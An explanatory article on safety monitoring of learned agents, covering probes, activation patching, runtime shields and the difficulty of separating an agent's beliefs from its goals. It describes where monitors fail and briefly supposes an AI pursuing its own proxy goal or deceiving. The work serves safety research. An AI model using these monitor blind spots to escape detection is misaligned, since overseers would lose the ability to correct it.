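# Reading the beliefs and goals of learned agents for safety monitoring

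## Learned policies, their internal states and the monitors that watch them

A learned agent is a program that acts in a game, a simulation or the physical world, and whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most such agents now use neural networks, whose inner workings are large arrays of unlabelled numbers. AI safety researchers ask whether some of those numbers function as beliefs (how the agent takes the world to be) and goals (which outcome its behaviour tends towards), and whether separate software could read them while the agent is running.

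Suppose a hospital delivery robot carrying a package for the pharmacy reaches a junction and turns into a corridor that builders have closed. The robot may wrongly represent the corridor as open because it failed to detect the barrier. It may have registered the closure but be heading for the wrong destination, such as a storeroom inside the closed stretch. Or it may be repeating a turn it made at this junction thousands of times in training, without computing where the turn leads. An outside observer could not tell these cases apart at the moment of the turn.

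A false belief, a wrong goal and a trained habit call for different responses. A robot with a false belief about its route will find another way once it receives the closure notice. The same notice does little for a robot with the wrong destination, which will look for another way into the storeroom until someone corrects the destination. A robot that repeats a trained turn may process the notice and turn anyway, so something has to block the turn and the engineers have to retrain the robot. "Belief" and "goal" refer here to functions and imply nothing about experience. Deciding whether a state counts as a belief or a goal, and when the two are separate, requires further criteria.

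Something similar happened on American roads in 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 driverless cars in June because they had failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones, and that California barred them from its freeways in November after further incursions. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the June recall filing, which gives two possible causes: the cars wrongly prioritized avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the zone, or both. The quoted passage does not specify which.

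### From observation to action

At each time step, an agent receives an observation from its sensors (a camera frame, a laser scan, the board of a game) and produces an action, such as a motor command or a move. The policy is the trained function that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this cycle as two functions. The update function, z′ = SU(z, a, o′), computes the agent's new internal state z′ from its previous state z, its last action a and the new observation o′. The policy π then maps the new state to the next action, a′ = π(z′).

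In reinforcement learning the agent also receives a reward, a number that scores each step according to a rule the designers wrote. Training pushes the policy towards a high return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A value function gives the return to expect from a given situation. The version that matters most for choosing actions is Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent that has learned Q can act by taking whichever action scores highest.

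Murphy illustrates discounting with a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 or 17 steps. At γ = 0.99, it is worth about 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If the reward is for the robot's delivery, which takes 15 steps through the corridor and 17 around it, the robot turns into the corridor. If the corridor is closed and the robot has to back out, so that delivery takes 40 steps, the true value of turning falls to about 0.67. A monitor that reads the robot's estimate of 0.86 can show that the robot rates the turn highly but not why, because Q combines what the robot expects to happen with what counts as success. The robot could arrive at 0.86 with either a false map or the wrong destination. Many agents learn the policy directly instead of computing Q, often alongside a simpler value function V(s) that scores situations but not individual actions.

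A robot in a building can see only part of it at a time. In Murphy's example, a single image of a door could come from many places, each of which may require a different action. This is called partial observability, and it makes a policy that reacts only to the current frame do worse than one that also uses the past. The ideal summary of the past is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the world given everything observed so far. For example, it might assign a 90 per cent chance to a corridor being open and 10 per cent to it being closed. Bayes' rule gives the update for each new observation, but the exact calculation is infeasible for most realistic worlds, so engineers approximate it. Some feed the policy the last few frames. A more powerful option is a recurrent network, which has a memory.

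A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and they change with each input. In a recurrent network, some activations carry over from one time step to the next. These form the hidden state, which serves as the network's memory. Murphy notes that the hidden state comes to summarize past observations implicitly, with no explicit notion of belief or uncertainty. No designer set aside a place in it for "corridor open", so if the network keeps track of the corridor, it does so in whatever format training happened to produce.

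### World models, rewards and demonstrations

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a world model, which represents how the world changes in response to actions, and uses it to choose its actions. Model-free methods learn the policy or the value function directly from experience. Murphy says a main reason to use a model is that model-free methods may need a great many interactions with the real environment before they find a good policy.

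For monitoring, it is useful to divide agents further by how they plan, as *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) does. An explicit planning agent, such as the game-playing system MuZero, chooses actions by running simulated futures through a world model. An implicit planning agent has no built-in planner, but its network has learned to plan internally. A non-planning agent does neither. An explicit planner's simulated futures are in a known place, so an engineer could look them up and check whether they go through the corridor. An implicit planner's computations are harder to inspect because they are hidden in its activations.

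Chung and colleagues judge whether an agent belongs in the implicit class by its behaviour, for example whether it performs better when it has more time to compute. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, object that complex learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour, and they look for the plan inside the network instead. The objection seems right, and it applies to beliefs and goals as well as plans.

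Many robots learn from demonstrations, without any reward. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes reinforcement learning, where a human expert scores the agent's behaviour, from imitation learning, where the expert demonstrates the task. Demonstrations are often a good choice in robotics because trial and error on a physical machine can be costly or unsafe (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). Some skills are also hard to express as a score, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup (*Physical AI*, 2026).

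The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning. Training adjusts the network to give more probability to the demonstrators' actions by minimising −log π(a | h, g) across the demonstrations, where a is the action the demonstrator took, h is the history up to that point and g is the task, such as a spoken instruction. This loss does not measure the consequences of actions, so a cloned robot may turn into the corridor just because its demonstrators always turned there, in recordings made before the building work. *Physical AI* warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success in operation, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the robot later meets.

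A policy trained by behavioral cloning has no reward function for a monitor to check. Even when a policy was trained with one, the reward function is limited evidence of the policy's goals, because the network may have learned to pursue something else.

### Reading and changing activations

The basic tool for reading a network's internal states is the linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a chosen quantity from the network's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers, since a probe takes a reading at one place without changing the network.

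To build a linear probe for whether the corridor is open, an experimenter lets the robot drive many routes in simulation and records the activations h of one layer at every step. Each step is labeled "open" or "closed" from the simulator's records. The experimenter then fits weights W and offsets b so that softmax(Wh + b), a weighted sum for each label turned into probabilities, matches the labels, and tests the result on fresh routes. The robot's own weights do not change. Labels can also describe later events. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Bush and colleagues label each square by how the agent will next step onto it, which is known only once the game is over.

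A high probe score doesn't necessarily show that the network has recognized something. If the barrier is in plain view, a probe can detect it from almost any layer that passes the image along, and the probe may be doing the recognition itself. Bush and colleagues therefore train baseline probes on the raw observation alone, and the gap between the two scores is the evidence about the network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a further check, in which the experimenter scrambles the labels and retrains the probe. A probe that still does well must be memorizing. Simple probes are less able to memorize, which is one reason to keep them linear.

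Whatever the baseline, a probe shows that information is present in the activations but, as Belinkov stresses, not that the network uses it. The robot might encode the closure accurately and still turn in. Testing whether the network uses the information requires a causal intervention, which means changing the activations during a run and checking whether behaviour changes as the proposed reading predicts.

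Ablation is a crude intervention in which the experimenter overwrites some activations with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and observes what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for a network, and that the same activations usually carry several pieces of information, so ablation disturbs them all at once. Ablation also tends to put the network in conditions it does not normally meet. If the robot stops after an ablation, its policy may have lost information about the corridor, or the ablation may have damaged the policy more generally.

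Patching is more precise, because the replacement values come from another run of the same network. *PatchLens* (2026) sets out the procedure for non-experts in three passes, which carry over to the robot as follows:

1. In the source run the barrier is in view and the robot drives past the corridor. The experimenter saves the activations.
2. In the target run the scene is the same except that there is no barrier, and the robot turns in.
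3. The experimenter repeats the target run, but overwrites the activations at one layer and one time step with those saved from the source run.

If the robot now drives past a visibly open corridor, the patched activations were sufficient to produce the avoidance in that scene. Patching in the opposite direction, from the run without a barrier into the run with one, tests whether the activations were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric. Suppose the robot stays out if either its camera pathway or its radio pathway signals a closure, and both do so in the source run. Patching either signal into the no-barrier run keeps the robot out, but removing just one from the barrier run changes nothing because the other remains. An experimenter who tried only removal, one pathway at a time, would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

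The result also applies only to the difference between the chosen runs. Researchers developed much of this method on language models, where the output is the next word. With an agent, however, a patch that changes one action also changes every observation after it, so the effect is easiest to isolate at the step where the patch is applied.

### The monitor in the loop

A safety monitor is a component outside the policy that watches the agent as it operates and can raise an alarm, block an action or stop the agent. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, write that monitors should be simple, because their value depends on being more reliable than what they watch.

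The classic design places a filter between the controller and the machine. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe how the filter takes in the system's state and the controller's intended command, then passes on a command as close to the intended one as safety permits. The filter has to look ahead, because once a car is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, no command can prevent the crash. Interventions vary in severity. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) distinguish shielding, which rejects or modifies a single action based on the monitor's verdict, from switching, which hands control to a simpler controller with verified safety properties. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets a robot arm's motion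 command to zero and locks its joint brakes.

None of this requires knowing what goes on inside the controller, which Hobbs and colleagues count as a strength. They open with the case of a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 in 2016. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system detected the coming impact, levelled the wings and pulled up. It did not need to determine whether the pilot was unconscious, distracted or mistaken about the altitude.

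A monitor that sees only inputs and outputs also works with any policy, including one whose maker keeps the network secret, and a separate team can build it. It could keep the delivery robot out of the corridor if it had an up-to-date map of closures. Without such a map, it has to rely on signs of trouble, which can be absent. One signal that Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *ActProbe* is disagreement between the successive short action sequences a robot policy outputs. A robot that turns smoothly and consistently into the wrong corridor may give no such sign. Even when the monitor does step in, it does not provide a diagnosis. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) observes that monitoring can prevent unsafe outcomes without explaining why a policy behaves as it does.

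A monitor that also sees internal states could in principle supply the diagnosis, but it needs access to the network. Someone also has to choose which layer to read, and Ferreira and colleagues found no settled guidance on that. Huang and colleagues argue that a robot policy's hidden features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so a detector can fit its training tasks but perform worse on new ones. Zheng and colleagues prefer monitors that use explicit, symbolic descriptions of the situation rather than opaque activations, because people can then trace each alarm to a written requirement. This is possible only where the designers have built in such descriptions.

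Suppose that probes for "corridor open" and "destination" have both passed the tests above, including the interventions. If the probes show "open" and "pharmacy" as the robot turns into the corridor, the monitor should send the closure notice. If they show "closed" and "storeroom", it should send a corrected destination. If they show "closed" and "pharmacy", neither state explains the turn. That suggests the robot is acting out of habit, and the monitor should block the action, although a faulty probe would produce the same readings.

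## What makes a belief or a goal a separate state

Beliefs and goals produce behaviour jointly, so anyone who watches only the behaviour sees their combined effect. Decision theory puts this in a formula. An agent that maximises expected value scores each action a by

EV(a) = Σₛ b(s) u(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability the agent gives to state s of the world and u(s, a) is the payoff from taking action a if s is the actual state. The belief is in b and the goal is in u, and the score depends only on their products.

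Suppose a delivery robot has one package for the pharmacy, behind the left door, and one for the laboratory, behind the right door. Exactly one door is unlocked, and the robot has time to try only one. Failing to deliver a package has a value of 0. Robot A believes the left door has a 0.8 chance of being unlocked and values each delivery at 1. The expected value is 0.8 for going left and 0.2 for going right, so it goes left. Robot B believes the left door has only a 0.4 chance of being unlocked, but it values the pharmacy delivery at 3 and the laboratory delivery at 1. The expected value is 1.2 for going left and 0.6 for going right, so B also goes left, even though it believes the left door is probably locked.

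Watching the robots longer at the same doors won't separate their beliefs from their goals. Each robot goes left whenever the odds on the left door, multiplied by the ratio of the payoffs, exceed 1. This product is 4 × 1 = 4 for A and ⅔ × 3 = 2 for B. If an observer showed both robots stronger and stronger evidence that the left door is locked, B would stop going left sooner, but this only measures the product. A robot C with a belief of ⅔ and equal payoffs would switch at the same point as B, because its product is also 2 (2 × 1).

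A choice between two doors that both lead to the pharmacy does distinguish A from B. The payoff, whatever it is, is now the same behind both doors, so only the belief can change the choice. A still goes left, while B goes right (1.2 against 1.8). Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that economists use the same method on people. Someone who would rather get a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true evidently thinks P is more likely. They add that the method fails with language models, which cannot collect the money and may not care about it.

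The method can work with robots, but only if someone builds the second pair of doors, the robot registers where they lead, and it chooses by expected value. A robot that goes left out of habit would go left at both pairs and be mistaken for A.

### Dropping the assumption of rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent that may be choosing badly. They study human preferences, but the core of the proof applies to any policy. They split a policy π into a reward function R, which specifies what the agent wants, and a "planner" p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner is more than a search through simulated futures, since it must also account for the agent's every bias, mistake and false belief. The observer knows π completely and looks for a pair (p, R) such that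 p(R) = π.

Such a pair exists for every reward function whatsoever, because p can be a function that ignores R and outputs π regardless. Three degenerate pairs fit any policy. Applied to the robot that turns into the closed corridor, they come out as follows:

- The reward is zero everywhere and the planner always outputs π. The robot wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The robot wants each of its movements for its own sake.
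- Both of these are negated. The robot is averse to every movement it makes, and unfailingly picks the worst one available.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help to choose between the pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Any pair that fits can be run to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are the policy plus a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum. And if a sensible pair (p, R) fits, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so preferring the simpler pair doesn't distinguish an agent that wants the package delivered from one that wants it undelivered but pursues the opposite of what it wants.

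Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. Their argument depends on the intricacy of human biases, so it is weaker for a small robot with a short reward function. In that case the sensible pair may be only as complex as the degenerate ones. Equal complexity would still give no reason to choose the sensible pair, and the problem of the negated pair would remain.

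They recommend adding assumptions about what counts as wanting something or acting reasonably, which observation cannot supply. One such assumption is that a state is a goal only if behaviour tends towards the outcome it picks out, which excludes the negated pair by definition. Access to the network also helps, because their result treats a policy purely as a mapping from situations to actions, and two networks with the same mapping can compute it in different ways.

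*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how much inferring a person's goals from their choices can depend on assumptions about their beliefs. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid and compares two short stretches of movement. One carries a penalty of 1 and ends at the left edge, while the other carries a penalty of 2 and heads towards the treasure. Someone who believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers the stretch to the edge. A learning system that assumes this person's beliefs are correct will infer that the person likes the left edge.

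Marklund and Van Roy instead score each stretch of movement by the rewards collected along it plus a value V for the place where it ends. V represents what the person expects to happen next, even if they are mistaken. They prove that the reward function recovered this way matches the person's real preferences if some reward function can express those preferences and the person compares stretches by imagining how each would continue. So goals can be distinguished from beliefs in choice data if the chooser meets both conditions. It is less clear why a trained robot policy would meet them, and most robot policies were not built to compare two stretches of movement.

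### How far behaviour predicts behaviour

A safety team may care more about what an agent will do in a new environment than about describing it correctly. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer about this from behaviour alone, under assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the agent picks the best action according to some world model, that the observer can measure the payoff it maximises, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The only unknown is what the agent believes about conditions it hasn't met.

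In the running example, an AI system chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. A clinic wants to use the system for patients on a second drug that fixes blood pressure at a certain value. In training, 40 per cent of patients had that value anyway. Treatment 1 worked for all of them, and treatment 0 for half, which is 20 per cent of all patients. The training data contain no information about how the other 60 per cent would respond at the new blood pressure. If, in the system's model, treatment 0 would cure all of those patients and treatment 1 none, then treatment 1's overall cure rate minus treatment 0's is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. If the model instead has treatment 1 curing all of them and treatment 0 none, the difference is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8.

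The system's preference for treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. This range is narrower than the full range of −1 to 1, but it includes zero, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two models that agree on every training observation but lead to opposite treatment choices.

Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the system's predictions may be off by a small amount (0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions), the range is about −0.55 to 0.88. If the system instead pursues its own proxy for health, which agrees with the real measure at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient is well, the guaranteed range is −0.64 to 0.82. It grows to the full −1 to 1 if nothing is known about how the proxy relates to health. The range is also −1 to 1 when the system learns that something about the patients has changed but the observer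 doesn't know how. The observer then can't rule out any decision, however much of the system's past behaviour is on record.

More varied evidence tightens the bounds, as when the agent is grounded in several environments or the new condition was already common in training. For the hospital robot, years of smooth driving through open corridors provide little evidence about closed ones, and a few dozen closures in training would provide more.

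### Attributing goals from outside

Observers can still try to attribute beliefs and goals systematically from behaviour. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) do this without access to the agent's network. They watch the agent, convert each moment into a short symbolic description, and count how often the agent takes each action in each described state and how often each next state follows. The result is a policy graph, with states as nodes and observed transitions as edges.

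A person then supplies the candidate goals, called "desires". Each desire is a set of states together with an action to perform there, such as docking with the charger when the battery is low and the charger is near. The agent's "intention" in a state s is the probability, computed using the graph, that it will fulfil the desire from s. The user chooses a commitment threshold, which is the minimum probability for attributing the intention to the agent. Lowering the threshold explains more of the behaviour but makes the attributions wrong more often.

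Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on pairs of agents that cook and serve onion soup in the game Overcooked, building each graph from 1,500 episodes. In one state, an agent stood at a finished pot holding a dish, yet its intention to serve was 0.505, barely over the threshold of 0.5. The graph helped explain the low figure. The agent's partner was near the dishes and often fetched one itself, and about half the time the first agent left the serving to its partner.

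In another kitchen layout, a counter separated the two agents, and the one on the left could not reach the pots or the serving area. It could only pass items across. The method assigned it no intentions, because nobody had put "pass items across" on the list of desires, although its partner's intentions jumped whenever it passed something over. The method can confirm only goals that a person has thought of. It also can't be used to reason about actions the agent was never observed taking. And since an intention here is the frequency of an outcome, robots A and B at their two doors and a robot that goes left out of habit all get the same score for "go left".

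### Whether a belief needs an inner part

One might say that having a goal just *is* behaving in a way that the goal predicts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a view close to this. His *True Believers* (1981) describes the "intentional strategy" for predicting a system, in which we treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour. On this view, a chess computer declines to take your knight because it knows that doing so would lose a rook, and even a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough.

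On this view, a system can have a belief without having an internal part that matches it. Dennett warns against picturing beliefs as sentences stored in the head, and suspects that language misleads us by making us state our beliefs and wants more exactly than we hold them. For example, a customer who asks for baked beans does not have a number of beans in mind. *Real Patterns* (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is an abstract point where no particular piece of matter has to be, yet it is real enough that we can use it to predict when a chair will tip. This usefulness distinguishes it from the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks Dennett has ever lost, which is equally well defined but of no interest to anyone.

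Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, hold that people ordinarily take beliefs and desires to be "functionally discrete" states that have a meaning and play a causal role in behaviour. They call this view propositional modularity. The states are discrete in that a person can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

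If two states are separate, one can also be active while the other is inactive. For example, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do either at the office. We ordinarily think there is a fact about which desire led her to go, even if either alone would have been enough. Ramsey and colleagues argue that networks of a certain kind, which store all their information across the same connections, contain no such discrete states. They leave open whether human minds work like those networks, but conclude that if so, beliefs as we ordinarily conceive them do not exist.

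Ramsey and colleagues would conclude that a network without discrete states has no beliefs, while Dennett would still attribute beliefs to it as long as the predictions succeed. Robots A and B differ on Dennett's account too, since they behave differently at the pharmacy doors. But his account is not enough for monitoring. The difference between A and B shows only in a situation that somebody has to stage, and a monitor has to act at the first pair of doors. A belief on his account is also like a chair's centre of gravity, which can be changed only by moving the chair's parts. A monitor that reads and corrects beliefs therefore needs the discreteness that Ramsey and colleagues describe, at least for the few states it reads.

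Experimenters can check whether a given network's beliefs and goals are discrete states. The pessimism about finding such states in networks concerned long-term memory, which is held in the weights. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) separates dispositional attitudes, which a network would hold in its weights, from occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment and would appear in its activations. The delivery robot's current representation of this corridor is occurrent. It could be a discrete pattern of activations even if the robot's general knowledge of corridors is spread across all its weights.

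Chalmers wants interpretability research to recover whole attitudes, each consisting of a proposition and a stance towards it. Finding the concepts active in a network is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system that represents "don't kill humans". The stance matters as well as the proposition, since an AI system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's goals and judgements as they occur. Chalmers is willing to apply this account even to a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70, and so he avoids the question of whether machines have minds.

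Philosophers commonly determine what an internal state represents by its information (what in the world it correlates with), its use (what it makes the system do), or both. Chalmers notes that probes rely on information and do not obviously extend to goals. In the robot example, a simulator can label every step "open" or "closed", but it has no record of the robot's goal to use as a label. If an experimenter uses the destination in the robot's instructions instead, the probe learns to detect the instructed destination, which does not establish whether the robot is heading there.

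### Four working tests

Herrmann and Levinstein turn considerations like these into four standards for belief-like representations in language models, each of which can be met to a degree. The representation should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a sentence does not change the reading. It should be uniform, so that the same decoding method works for statements about cities and about numbers. And the model should use the representation in producing its output.

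Herrmann and Levinstein think none of these criteria, including accuracy, is enough alone. Earlier researchers had trained probes on a language model's internal activations to tell true sentences from false ones. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent once Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

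These standards cover beliefs only, and they don't ask whether a belief is distinct from a goal. Coherence is also awkward for robots, most of whose states are not sentences that can be negated or rephrased. Adapted to agents that have both beliefs and goals, the standards and the arguments above suggest four tests:

1. An experimenter can decode the state from the network's activations better than from the raw observation alone.
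2. The policy uses the state, so that changing it changes behaviour in the way the reading predicts.
3. The experimenter can edit the belief without changing the goal, and the goal without changing the belief.
4. The reading stays accurate outside the conditions in which the experimenter trained the probe.

It is hard to test whether an agent uses a belief without knowing its goal, because the goal determines what editing the belief should do. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller. If an experimenter writes "closed" into a robot's activations, the robot should take another route if it is heading to the pharmacy, but turn in if it was sent to inspect closures. A belief and a goal therefore have to be tested together, as independent editing does, and they are separable if they pass.

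The two-door robots show what to look for. Suppose A and B are two runs of one network, and that in B's run a message has marked the pharmacy package as urgent. Combining the two beliefs with the two sets of payoffs gives four cases:

| Belief in the left door | Payoffs (left, right) | Expected values (left, right) | Robot goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | left (robot A) |
| 0.4 | 3, 1 | 1.2, 0.6 | left (robot B) |
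| 0.4 | 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 | right |
| 0.8 | 3, 1 | 2.4, 0.2 | left |

If the experimenter patches B's belief into A's run, the robot should go right. Patching A's payoffs into B's run should also send it right, while patching A's belief into B's run should change nothing. If A still goes left after receiving B's belief, the patch may have carried B's payoffs along with the belief and turned A into B. Reading a payoff probe again after the patch would help to show whether that happened. These edits distinguish A from B at the original doors, which watching the robots there could not do. A failed edit is weaker evidence, since the experimenter may have edited the wrong activations.

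Readings must hold outside the training conditions, or they may fail as the truth probes did. If every closed corridor in the simulator has orange cones in front of it, a probe for "closed" may be detecting cones instead. It would then pass in the simulator and fail when a closure is marked with tape. Causal interventions do not rule this out, because a robot that avoids cones will also respond to edits to its cone detector.

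### A policy with nothing to separate

Some competent policies fail the test even when the probe and the edit both work correctly. Suppose a robot moves along a straight corridor towards a target. Its position is x and the target's position is g, both in metres. The policy computes only the displacement d = g − x, and drives forward when d is positive and backward when it is negative. The robot reaches every target, and an observer using Dennett's intentional strategy would predict its behaviour well by saying that it knows where it is and wants to be at g.

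A probe can read the number d, and changing it from 3 to −3 sends the robot the other way, so d meets the tests of decoding and use. But the robot's goal and its belief about its position can't be edited independently. With the robot at 2 and the target at 5, d is 3. The experimenter would make the same edit, setting d to 1, to make the robot "believe" it is at 4 or "want" to be at 3 instead of 5. There is therefore no fact about whether the belief or the goal has changed.

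A careless experimenter could miss this. If every training run starts at position 0 and the experimenter reads the activations at the first step, d equals g, and a probe trained on the target's position will score perfectly. If the robot instead starts at 2 with the target at 5, the same probe will give the target's position as 3.

Suppose the robot is at 2 and should stop at 5, but d is 6. This value is consistent with a robot that believes it is at −1 or one that is heading for 8. A monitor with its own position sensor can calculate that d should be 3 and stop the robot before it overshoots. But it has no basis for choosing between correcting the robot's position and correcting its destination, because the policy doesn't represent them separately.

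## How learned agents encode beliefs about the world

A robot whose next movement depends only on the displacement to its target does not need a separate belief about its own position. In many tasks, though, the best action depends on something the agent cannot currently observe, such as whether a corridor around the corner is still closed, and the agent has to infer it from earlier observations. Probability theory determines how an ideal agent would do this, so researchers can calculate the ideal belief in a simple environment and check whether a network's activations contain it.

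### Updating a belief

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write the Bayes update of a belief state b, after the agent takes action a and observes o′, in a form equivalent to

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′, so the sum is the agent's forecast of the new state before it receives the new observation. O(o′ | s′) is the probability of that observation if s′ is the true state. Multiplying the forecast by this probability gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. The sign ∝ means the agent then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

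Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor for closures that is right 85 per cent of the time, whether the corridor is open or closed. The robot starts at 0.5 and nobody moves the barrier, so its forecast is simply its old belief. A reading of "closed" gives

b(closed) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and another "closed" gives

b(closed) = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97

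If the next reading is "open", it cancels one of the earlier readings and the belief returns to 0.85. A belief can also weaken over time. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the builders have removed the barrier since the last reading, the 0.97 falls to about 0.87 before the robot looks again. This calculation is valid only if the sensor's errors are independent. If a strip of reflective tape would cause the same error every time, repeating the reading adds no information and the belief should stay at 0.85.

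### Why training may produce a belief state

Suppose one robot has read "closed" twice, and another has read "closed", "open", "closed", "closed". Both should now assign a probability of 0.97 to the corridor being closed. Every course of action has the same expected value for both robots, so the same action is best for both, and neither gains anything by remembering the order of its readings. In general, the value Q of an action depends on the agent's history only through the belief state. Statisticians call such a summary of the history a sufficient statistic.

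A recurrent network could keep a belief in its hidden state. It updates that state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation, just as a Bayes update computes a new belief from the previous belief, the last action and the new observation. Because of this parallel, Lambrechts and colleagues expect a network trained to estimate the Q-function to approximate the Bayes update in its hidden state.

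However, a belief state is enough to choose the best action under any reward, while training usually involves only one. In the delivery example, the robot's discounted reward was 0.86 through an open corridor, 0.67 if it had to back out of a closed one, and 0.84 by the longer way around. Entering the corridor is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of closure is below about a tenth. Starting from 0.5, one "open" reading lowers that chance to 0.15 and two lower it to 0.03, so the robot needs two more "open" readings than "closed" ones. A hidden state could store only the difference between the two counts. A probe could convert that difference back into the belief, since each "closed" reading multiplies the odds of closure by 0.85/0.15 and each "open" reading divides them by the same amount. But this task doesn't reward the network for tracking anything except the corridor.

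### Beliefs in recurrent networks

Lambrechts and colleagues tested their expectation in a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent observes whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end. It then has to walk a 50-step corridor and turn the right way. The researchers trained recurrent networks of five designs to estimate Q. At intervals during training, they measured the mutual information between the hidden state and the exact belief, meaning the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

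The maze has 102 states in which the agent still has to act (51 positions in each of two layouts), so a complete record would contain log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return, and the linear correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82. The correlation fell to 0.55 when the agent moved in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. It was about 0.6 in a different task, where the agent climbed a mountain and could sense only a noisy measure of its altitude.

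A total in bits can be misleading, though, because position accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits and the layout for only 1. A network that tracked its position perfectly but retained no information about where the treasure was would exceed 5 bits and still turn the wrong way half the time. Measuring each fact separately is more useful for a monitor.

Lambrechts and colleagues added variables to a maze task that changed at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them as well. During training, the hidden state came to carry more information about the maze and less about the added variables. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. But with four added variables, the hidden state still carried more bits about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

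Networks can develop belief-like states even when they choose no actions. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues trained recurrent networks to output one number, the expected future reward. They simulated an experiment on mice in which an odour is followed 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later by a drop of liquid, except on 10 per cent of trials, when no liquid arrives. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that no liquid will come, so predicting reward well requires something like a belief about the current trial. The exact belief is a probability distribution over 25 states that track elapsed time.

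After training, a linear readout of a network's 50 units explained 67 per cent of the variance in the exact beliefs, up from 41 per cent before. In an easier version of the task, where the liquid always came, it explained 61 per cent, up from 38 per cent. An untrained recurrent network with random connections still retains traces of its recent inputs, and a readout can construct a belief from them. A baseline probe on the current observation would miss this, so researchers also need to compare a network with memory to an untrained copy of itself.

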